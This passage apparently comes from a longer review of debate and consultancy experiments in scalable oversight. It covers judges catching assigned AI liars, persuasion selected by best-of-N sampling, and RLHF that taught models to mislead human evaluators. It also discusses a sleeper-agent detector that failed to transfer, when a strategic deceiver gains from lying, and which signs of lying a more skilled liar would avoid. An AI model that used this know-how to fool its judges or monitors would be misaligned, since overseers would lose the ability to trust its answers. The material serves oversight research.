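Judges made mistakes for much the same reasons as they had with human experts. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters' skill, rather than the judges', limited accuracy.

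The results depended a good deal on the quotation checker. Model judges were less accurate when they saw arguments without quotations, because a liar could invent more freely. They were most accurate when they saw only quotations, so the liar's arguments reduced accuracy more than the honest side's arguments improved it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Their results therefore apply to questions where an opponent can find decisive evidence and the judge can reliably check that it is real.

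### Choosing the most persuasive of sixteen arguments

To study the effect of more persuasive experts, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of each argument and a second model picks one. The second model played a judge who had not read the story. It compared each version with a stock reply from the other side, and the version that made it most confident in the expert's answer went into the transcript. The strongest experts used N = 16.

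This selection made experts more persuasive in both protocols, but it made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

In debate, selection made both sides more persuasive, but it helped the side with the right answer more. One likely reason is that stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and a story usually contains better evidence for the right answer.

Selection helped lying consultants, who have no opponent, more than truthful ones. Suppose half the consultants lie, and judges believe the truthful ones 90% of the time and the lying ones 60% of the time. Accuracy is then ½ × (90% + 40%) = 65%. If selection raises the 90% to 93% and the 60% to 75%, accuracy falls to ½ × (93% + 25%) = 59%, even though truthful consultants have also become more convincing.

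Khan and colleagues suggest that this happened because models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones. Selection might then help the wrong side more by letting the consultant "explore deceptive approaches". They did not test this explanation. Truthful consultants may simply have had less room to improve, and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer might use a better quotation rather than a new kind of deception.

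In the tests with model judges, the model that picked the arguments was usually the same model that judged them, so it had unusually good information about what would persuade the judge. When a different model picked the arguments, accuracy in debate rose less. The general pattern still held for other model judges and in a smaller test with people. As consultants, two weaker models misled people less than GPT-4-Turbo did, but as debaters they also helped people less.

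Best-of-N is a limited substitute for training because it can choose only among arguments the model already produces. A trained model could learn strategies that would almost never appear in sixteen attempts. Kenton and colleagues also found the method less powerful than these results suggest. When they sampled four arguments and let the debater's own model choose among them, judge accuracy did not change substantially.

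### Questions with nothing hidden

Hiding the story from the judge makes it depend on the experts, but a future overseer may have all the relevant information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues had little success in this situation. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than with the best single-model method.

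Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. Five had no hidden text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the experts, and four models of different strength as the judges.

Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because half the time its judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer. A judge who answers alone is a more demanding baseline. When the article was hidden, debate beat this baseline for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All the judges still did better when they could read the article.

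On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made GPT-3.5 a slightly more accurate judge and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. It made no statistically significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Kenton and colleagues regard the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative, because Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself and so was no weaker than the models it judged.

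Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the strongest judge chose wrongly, and attributed 11 to the judge's own mistakes in logic. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw. Developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. Kenton and colleagues suggest training models to judge debates.

The experiments also included open consultancy, in which the expert argues for the answer it would have given anyway. The expert was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. Judges believed it almost equally often whether it was right or wrong.

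Invented numbers show why this is a problem. Suppose the expert is right 84% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers regardless. The judge's accuracy is

0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 77%,

which sounds respectable. But 84% of the accepted answers are right, exactly the same as before anyone judged them. Training on these decisions would reward the expert's mistakes as readily as its correct answers.

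In open debate, where a second model argues against the expert's choice, judges accepted right answers somewhat less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. If a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, accuracy in the same example falls slightly to 75%, but the share of accepted answers that are right rises to 89%. A method can therefore provide better training feedback while lowering judge accuracy.

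Kenton and colleagues regard their results as weak evidence about training because they only prompted their models. Later work has begun to study training, including *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses a critic with no assigned side.

### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

Judge accuracy depends partly on how often the expert chooses to be honest. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call the extreme case OpenTrust, a protocol in which the judge always believes the answer the expert picks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expert, OpenTrust would have scored above 90% on a sample of school mathematics problems.

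Their alternative asks how much better the expert does by telling the truth. Experimenters run the protocol twice on each question, once with the expert arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the expert has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the expert has argued for that instead. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from different sessions. If the judge believes a truthful expert with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is

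log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

If the judge believes both with probability 0.7, the difference is zero and the expert gains nothing from honesty. OpenTrust also scores zero. A negative score would mean the protocol rewards lying.

In practice, Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero. This version equals 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), so the same example scores 0.4. For yes-or-no decisions, it ranks debate and assigned consultancy in the same order as judge accuracy, because accuracy in both cases is 50% plus half the gap. The measure is more useful for protocols in which the expert chooses its answer, and for comparisons with a judge working alone.

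Sudhir and colleagues tested this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini, a small model, as the judge. Some of the experts had calculators, but the judge did not.

| Protocol | Score | Gap in belief between truth and lie |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

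Debate did best, but only modestly better than a judge working alone, as in Kenton and colleagues' tests where nothing was hidden from the judge. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument with no questions from the judge. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate, although the consultants also worked from a different prompt. By contrast, Khan and colleagues had found that further questioning made model judges less likely to believe a lying consultant.

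The measure still depends on models simulating dishonesty. Sudhir and colleagues say that all such results assume current models can imitate honest and dishonest behaviour reasonably well when told to.

### Experts that choose their own side

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) objected to assigning positions at all, because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy artificially weak and can make debate look better than it is. In its experiments, a proposer model wrote its own solution and argued for it, and a critic then decided for itself whether to agree. The baseline was the same proposer arguing without a critic.

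The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Judges saw the problem and a proposed solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

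| Experts and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked the solution, no critic | Judge checked the solution, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

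The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. The first gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, and the last two gains are not statistically significant.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to show a general rule, and the stronger models differed from the weaker ones in many other ways. In the successful pairings, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rounds changed few verdicts.

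This design provides a fairer baseline, but no model is told to argue for a wrong answer. The wrong solutions were the proposer's own errors, so the experiment mostly tests whether a critic helps a judge catch honest mistakes. Letting the critic agree also removes a safeguard, because a deceptive critic could endorse a bad solution, whereas the rules of ordinary debate require it to object. The critics in these experiments had no reason to deceive, but most of their errors were still endorsements of incorrect solutions.

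### Human and model judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) again assigned debaters their positions, but used much stronger debaters. Its five experiments involved 507 people in total. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. It had no hidden text to draw on, so its advantage came from what it already knew and how well it could argue.

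People chose the statement they believed, read a debate about it, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. A different group read consultancies, and its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The contrast between debate and consultancy is uncertain. The debate group started below 50%, so some of its improvement could have come from people changing their guesses at random. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the difference between their final scores could also be chance. Combining several people's answers, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%, still far below the 88% in the hidden-story debates, where verified quotations could often settle the question.

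Most model judges gained little or nothing. When not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had less to add.

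They also required debaters to keep to a consistent general position, because they feared that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreement and express the same view in different words.

### What assigned lies test, and what they leave out

When experimenters assign the answers, they can have models argue for wrong answers as often as for right ones. A model that chooses its own answers may make few errors for the judge to catch. Assignment also lets the same model argue for both answers, so a judge can't succeed just by learning which model to trust. These experiments are therefore a good way to find out whether a judge can tell a true case from a false one when both debaters are trying to win, and whether an opponent can expose selective quotation.

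Random assignment spreads the lies evenly over easy and hard questions, and some evidence suggests this makes them easier to catch. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers the expert would have chosen itself than wrong answers the experimenters assigned at random. Their explanation is that the questions an expert gets wrong are harder than average. An expert that lied on purpose could also seek out harder questions.

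Khan and colleagues' human judges varied much more in how well they resisted lying consultants than in how often they believed truthful ones. This held across both judges and questions, although much of the variation across questions may be noise because each question had only a few judgements. A deceiver that could tell which judges were easily fooled, and on which questions, would do better than the average liar in the experiment.

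An average score can hide such weak points. Suppose the judge rates a truthful expert 80 points more believable than a lying one on 90 questions out of 100, but rates the lying expert 20 points higher on the other 10. The average gap is 70 points in favour of truth, yet a model that lied only on those 10 questions would be believed more than a truthful one each time it lied. Sudhir and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the worst scores as well as the average. Carro and colleagues likewise say that their fixed statements test average robustness, not robustness against the worst claims an adversary could find.

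A judge who knows that a consultant's position is random also has no reason to defer to it. Recchia and colleagues point out that people may accept a capable model's real answer because the model is usually right, and that such experiments can't measure this bias.

Assigned debaters also have no reason of their own to lie, whereas a strategic deceiver would weigh the benefit of success against the cost of being caught. If success is worth B, discovery costs C and the lie has a chance p of being believed, lying pays when

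p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C).

If the loss from being discovered is nine times the gain from success, the model should lie only when it estimates a more than 90% chance of being believed. Nearly all of its lies would then be of a kind that makes up only a small part of an experiment with random assignment.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) tested models before a judge whose stated views conflicted with their own. When the models could choose a side, they tended to choose the judge's. When they had to argue both sides, they were more persuasive on the side they believed, although their arguments for the other side were rated higher for quality. Assigning a position prevents a model from choosing the side the judge favors, and often makes it argue for something it would otherwise reject.

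Khan and colleagues share Kenton and colleagues' concern that honesty training makes these models weak liars, and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. On subjects such as mathematics, where it is hard to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, models sometimes concede instead of defending it. Khan and colleagues expected helpful-only models to do better on such subjects. Repeating the experiments with helpful-only models would show how much honesty training had helped the judges, but these models would still be lying because they were told to, on questions the experimenters had picked.

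## How judges recognise an assigned liar

A judge may reject a wrong answer because the evidence is against it, or because the expert defending it behaves like a liar. Researchers count both verdicts as correct. But the second relies on a tell, a feature of style or behaviour that reveals who is defending the wrong answer, regardless of the merits of the argument. A strategic deceiver may not have the same tells as a model told to lie.

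Tells probably affected the results of Michael and colleagues' hidden-story experiment. When GPT-4 was the consultant, human judges were right 74% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 87% if it argued for the wrong one. With human consultants, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 60% when the consultant argued for the wrong one. If the 76 AI sessions were split evenly between right and wrong answers, the 13-point difference for GPT-4 amounts to five sessions out of 38, which could easily be chance. The 27-point difference in judges' accuracy between AI liars and human liars is much less likely to be chance.

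Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie, or a good argument for the other side, was a strong signal to judges that the model was defending the wrong answer. An honest consultant could not signal as clearly that it was defending the right one, so judges might continue to doubt it.

### How GPT-4 gave itself away

Participants met regularly to compare tactics, including some for questioning AI experts. They suggested asking the model to summarise the whole story, because a model defending the wrong answer might reveal the right one. They also suggested asking about the answer it was not defending, since models "often give themselves away". Judges learned to suspect arguments with very few quotations, or with quotations unrelated to the claims around them, which participants thought models produced because they were "bad at spin".

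One example is the question of why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold arms to the Cubans. In the AI debate, the judge asked both copies of GPT-4 for a summary. The copy defending the wrong answer said that Pashkov left an invoice in a stolen car to implicate the Cubans, a fact the human consultant had withheld, and quoted evidence for it. Its opponent had already mentioned the invoice, so the copy could not hide it, but a better liar would have tried to explain it away. The judge still gave the right answer only a 65% probability, remarking that the debate had become circular.

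In the AI consultancy on this question, GPT-4 was assigned the right answer. The judge told it to pretend to be a debater for the other side and give all the evidence. It replied with one quotation and a comment that the other side's reading fitted the story less well. After one more exchange, the judge went from 50% to 99% for the right answer. The consultant had never mentioned the invoice or the Cubans' arrest, and most of its quotations were about another part of Pashkov's scheme. The judge gave no reason, so the weak case for the other side may not have been decisive. If it was, a capable liar could pass the same test by writing a weak case for the truth. The human consultant had similarly played down evidence for the truth when he called the Cubans' arrest a tough sell.

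### How much the tells may have helped

If half the consultants were honest, overall accuracy is the average of the two rates:

½ × (74% + 87%) ≈ 80%.

If GPT-4 had lied as well as the human consultants did, judges would have been right about its lies only 60% of the time, and the average would be

½ × (74% + 60%) = 67%.

Guessing gives 50%, so judges would lose more than two-fifths of their advantage over guessing.

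This calculation assumes that judges would still believe honest AI consultants 74% of the time. Judges might believe them less often, because not spotting an obvious lie would no longer be reassuring. Alternatively, a model that lied as well as people do might also argue better for the truth. If judges believed it 88% of the time when it was honest, as they did with people, their average accuracy would be 74%, the same as with human consultants. The calculation also uses 60% as judges' accuracy against a skilled liar, although the human liars may also have given themselves away in some ways.

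A similar calculation suggests how common the tells were. Suppose judges always caught a model that gave itself away, and otherwise did as well as they had against people. If a share x of the lying models gave themselves away, then

x + (1 − x) × 0.60 = 0.87,

which makes x about two-thirds. Judges who learned to rely on such tells could become too trusting when they saw none. If two-thirds of liars give themselves away and no honest consultant appears to, a consultant who shows no tell has a 75% chance of being honest, up from 50%. A deceiver without tells would benefit from that extra trust.

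### Models that concede

The most obvious sign of an assigned liar is a concession. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, even when told not to. Concessions raise judge accuracy without requiring any skill from the judge. As Khan and colleagues point out, a model that always conceded when assigned the wrong answer would produce 100% judge accuracy, but the protocol would be useless when nobody, including the model, knew which answer was wrong.

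Using the best distractor as the wrong answer helped, because a long story usually contains passages that seem to support that answer. On datasets such as MMLU, a model might introduce a subtle error to reach its assigned answer and then admit the error, and prompting did not solve this problem.

Prompting worked better on the stories, though the results were fragile. Khan and colleagues had models repeat their assigned answer before arguing for it. But one small change to the consultant's prompt led it to concede on an extra 3% of questions, and some changes that worked with Claude models did not work with GPT models. Debaters also conceded more often when they revised a draft after a second model criticised it, because the critic could ask for improvements that the wrong side had no way to make. Debaters with the wrong answer were more likely to mention the critique in their public arguments,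 so the researchers discarded responses containing the word "critique". Otherwise a judge might have learned to spot the liar without considering the story.

Khan and colleagues tried giving the debater with the wrong answer a separate prompt with tips on deception. Judge accuracy rose, but usually because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. They therefore chose prompts by debaters' overall win rate across right and wrong answers, which penalises concessions.

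They attribute the concessions to honesty training, and Michael and colleagues suspect that it also made GPT-4 a worse liar. This is plausible, but neither team compared the same model with and without such training.

In Khan and colleagues' final experiment, human judges did worse with lying consultants than with truthful ones, the opposite of the earlier study's result with GPT-4. The later consultants used a newer model and improved prompts, and each argument was the most persuasive of sixteen. Any of these changes could have removed signs of lying, but the reversal shows that an AI consultant arguing for a false answer isn't necessarily easy to catch.

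### Which tells would survive a better liar

Some of GPT-4's tells came from a lack of skill. It quoted little, but lying doesn't require that. Human consultants used an average of 402 of the 500 characters they could quote each round, compared with 169 for GPT-4. If half the human consultants were lying, the liars averaged at least about 304 characters, even if the honest ones used all 500. A more capable model could also choose quotations that supported its claims.

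An assigned liar's concessions, fair summaries and good arguments for the other side probably come from honesty training. This training may also explain why Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument in Khan and colleagues' experiments. A strategic deceiver should rarely show these signs, because it has not learned the honesty that produces them.

Judges can also recognise a liar because a false account has to avoid or explain facts that a true one can use. In one of Michael and colleagues' consultancies, the question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a body altered for life on another planet. A human consultant argued that it was superhuman powers. The right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The consultant quoted only a fragment about the advantages of changeling bodies, so the judge used the position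 numbers attached to quotations to request the words in between. The judge learned that high pay had attracted few volunteers and that a law let convicts earn their freedom by working as changelings. The judge chose correctly, though Michael and colleagues say this outcome was unusual for a consultancy.

Only this last kind of sign should still appear when the liar is more skilled, and even then a judge may not find it, because a careful liar would quote passages whose surrounding text does not undermine the claim. The sign is also partly evidence against the claim, so it falls between a tell and an ordinary counterargument.

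Some signs of lying could have more than one cause. A liar might quote little because it argues badly or because the story offers little support for its answer. Dishonest human debaters took longer to write, perhaps because a false case is harder to construct, but practice might shorten the delay.

Michael and colleagues warn against training debaters only from models that are already helpful and honest. Honest debaters would then get no practice against the deceptive strategies of a more capable liar, and might be unable to counter them.

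### Removing tells, and misreading them

Experimenters try to remove clues to lying that have nothing to do with the argument. Michael and colleagues hid response times and concealed participants' identities until everyone had completed a feedback form. Khan and colleagues assigned consultants' answers at random, without giving each judge equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants. With an equal split, a judge who had agreed with several consultants in a row might have expected the next ones to be lying.

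Judges who rely on style can also make mistakes. In three of the 24 failed human debates and two of the 25 failed consultancies, the judge gave too much weight to superficial features of the honest side's behaviour. Michael and colleagues found another category of error in two of the debates and two of the consultancies, where rhetoric or style swayed the judge. Participants advised one another to hide their frustration, and warned judges not to believe an expert just because the expert engaged with them.

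These counts understate how much judges relied on style, because they include only sessions that ended in the wrong answer and so leave out judges who relied on style but happened to be right.

### Whether newer models still give themselves away

Researchers still take precautions against concessions. The consultants in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) could choose which side to defend, but their instructions forbade them to abandon it. Such rules, like Carro and colleagues' requirement of a consistent position, show that researchers expect concessions, but not how often they occur.

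Recent results suggest that newer models, at least when prompted carefully, don't reveal their assigned role the way GPT-4 did. In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, people working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a paid human persuader argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. Accuracy probably wouldn't have fallen this far if the models had regularly conceded or refused.

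In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, people did no better than chance, so any tells in Claude Opus 4.5's arguments did not help them much. With only 80 people, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the effect of a weak tell could have gone undetected. When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as judge without an assigned prior belief, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy.

Newer models have a recognisable style. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's side of a conversation averaged about 70 words, compared with 14 for a human persuader, and Claude used more repetitive rhetorical patterns. These features distinguish a model from a person, but they would help a judge identify the liar in a debate between two models only if they differed between a model's truthful and false arguments.

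The share of people who followed Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed its true ones did not fall significantly. People may have learned to notice something about the false arguments. They may also have started to rely more on their own knowledge, which would weaken false arguments more than true ones.

### How an experiment could measure tells

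Experimenters could show people transcripts without the question, the answers or the quotations, and ask them to guess which expert was assigned the wrong answer. If each assignment were equally common and the remaining text contained no clues, guesses would be right 50% of the time. About 200 independent transcripts would give an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate of 60%. The guessers should first see many examples with feedback, because the judges in Michael and colleagues' study had months to learn the models' habits.

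Without the quotations, the arguments still contain some evidence because they describe the story. To control for this, experimenters could edit a story so that the same answer is true in one version and false in the other, then have the same model defend it in both. They could also count concessions separately. If liars concede in 20% of sessions, the reported detection rate would be 68% even if judges caught only 60% of the liars who kept arguing.

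In Khan and colleagues' test of the quotation system, adding arguments to the quotations made the model judge less accurate, so any help from tells in the wording was smaller than the harm from misleading arguments. A single accuracy score can't separate these two effects, but asking the judge to guess the assignment could.

Repeating the guessing test with different liars would help identify what causes a tell. If the tell disappears in a helpful-only version of the same model, honesty training probably caused it. If it fades as models become better at arguing, it probably came from low skill. A tell that remains in the most capable helpful-only model is more likely to come from the claim being false.

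Researchers could also examine why judges were right. Michael and colleagues used a feedback form to ask judges how sound their reasoning had been, and debaters whether the judge had decided for the right reasons. Asking the same questions about correct verdicts would help show how many depended on evidence and how many on a liar's mistakes.

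## Experiments that train models to win a judge's approval

A model told to argue for a wrong answer has usually had no practice with the judge it faces. Training gives it practice by having it answer thousands of questions while a judge, or a substitute for one, scores each answer. The model learns to give more answers like those that scored well, whether or not they were correct.

### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

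RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training changes the probability of each answer in proportion to

starting probability × exp(approval / β).

In a hypothetical example, a judge approves 70% of a model's right answers, 10% of its clumsy wrong ones and 90% of its persuasive wrong ones.

| | Right | Clumsy wrong | Persuasive wrong | Judge's approval |
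|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 44% |
| Moderate training (β = 0.25) | 77% | 6% | 17% | 70% |
| Heavy training (β = 0.05) | 15% | under 1% | 85% | 87% |

The judge's approval rises throughout training, but accuracy first improves and then collapses. An overseer without an answer key sees only the approval. Even after moderate training, when the model is much more accurate than before, the share of its errors that are persuasive has grown from a tenth to nearly three-quarters.

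Accuracy collapses only because the judge approves persuasive wrong answers more often than right ones. If it approved 60% of the persuasive wrong answers instead of 90%, accuracy would keep rising with training. An opponent that exposes persuasive errors might therefore prevent the collapse, even without catching all of them.

### Readers and programmers after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model read a QuALITY story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, and another with a reward model built from users' comparisons of chatbot replies on the website Chatbot Arena.

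In the programming task, a second small model wrote solutions to competition problems. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how people checked programs. Because people wrote two or three simple tests on average, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.59, compared with 0.63).

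The final judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes with the story and the model's argument, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Their verdicts were never used as rewards, so any judges the models misled were people they had not trained against. The judges were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

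| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change. In the first reading condition, judges did worse than chance after training.

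Judges put in at least as much effort when evaluating the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the condition, 71% to 90% of judges made more mistakes after the model was trained. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049) because only ten people took part. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

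Before RLHF, the reading model's false arguments were sometimes irrelevant or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the model's invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of a judge's three to five tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed the judge's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so judges depended more on tests, and it contained fewer of the common mistakes they looked for first. Training left these hard-to-spot errors by removing the easier ones, without anyone choosing them.

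### A detector that did not carry over

Wen and colleagues then tried a detector that had reached a nearly perfect AUROC of 99.3% on "sleeper agents", models that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Its designers compared the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was a helpful AI, and used the difference to recognise bad behaviour.

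Wen and colleagues strengthened the detector by adding a small trained network and searching for the best settings, but on their own model it still did little better than guessing.

One possible reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two distinct behaviors, and the detector only has to detect that switch. A model trained for approval writes every program the same way and may not represent its failures as failures. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the detector might still catch a model that represents its own claims as false. Either way, success on models built to deceive was a poor predictor of whether the detector would find errors that ordinary training had selected.

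### The dispute over the set-up

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll make the strongest criticism of these results. They examined the code and found that, during training, the reading model saw only the opening of each story and its reward model saw none of it. By GPT-4o's estimate, the opening was too short to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. Without the story, the reward model could reward an argument only for sounding right.

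Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the original code and, as in the original, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, which suggests that it was no longer working out the answer and was only learning to argue. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

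A third run used the new model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The text cut from the stories explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the original decline also depended on the older model, the older prompts or both.

The programming task had similar but milder problems. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect in the programming task.

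Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limits were deliberate. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text either, and that judges in the hidden-story experiments had no access to the text. They also said they had never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive people, and that many companies shorten training inputs. The critics answered that the hidden-story judges had verified quotations, which this reward model lacked.

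The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the reading model. Scalable oversight is about overseers who can't see the evidence. But a model that can't see the evidence either is not an expert, and it has nothing to gain from honesty because it doesn't know the honest answer. The programming result is therefore better evidence, even though it had only ten judges. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests, so they have not shown that people would resist being misled by a model trained with the corrected set-up. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt how much of that incentive Wen and colleagues' experiment measured.

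### Training debaters against themselves

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, but they did not train their consultants to win. Later researchers trained consultants to win, and trained debaters for comparison. The models still had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, so these experiments combine assigned dishonesty with training to persuade a judge.

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt with versions of Claude 2. Two copies of the model each wrote one argument about a hidden QuALITY story without seeing the other's. The copy that the judge believed got a reward, and the other got an equal penalty. Radhakrishnan measured debating skill with Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses. The ratings rose with training, and rose further when he also used the judge's preferences to pick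 the best of several arguments.

Judge accuracy improved from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 new questions. Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on correct answers, and both figures are averages over the same mix of weak and strong debaters, so the improvement came from the judge. Better debaters had no strong effect on accuracy. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably because the models of the time were limited.

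In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated the two effects by keeping the judge fixed. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time.

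The debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. At each turn it wrote two speeches, the researchers played out the rest of the debate from both, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct. The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate in debates between copies of the trained debater than in debates between copies of the starting version (p < 10⁻⁶).

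Training for consultancy also made the model more convincing, but judge accuracy did not improve. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before training and 50% afterwards. Accuracy averaged 68%, so the judge accepted right answers 36 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If that gap stayed constant, acceptance of right answers rose from 54% to 68% and acceptance of wrong answers nearly doubled, from 18% to 32%, with no change in accuracy.

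Debate and consultancy training also had different effects on how the models quoted the story. The trained debater quoted 96% more words than before training, while the trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the consultant's change was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a different judge, GPT-4o. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with the new one (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Much of what the consultants learned seems specific to the original judge.

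Most of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides. Arnesen and colleagues took the consultants' arguments for each answer and presented them in several ways, with these average accuracies:

| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

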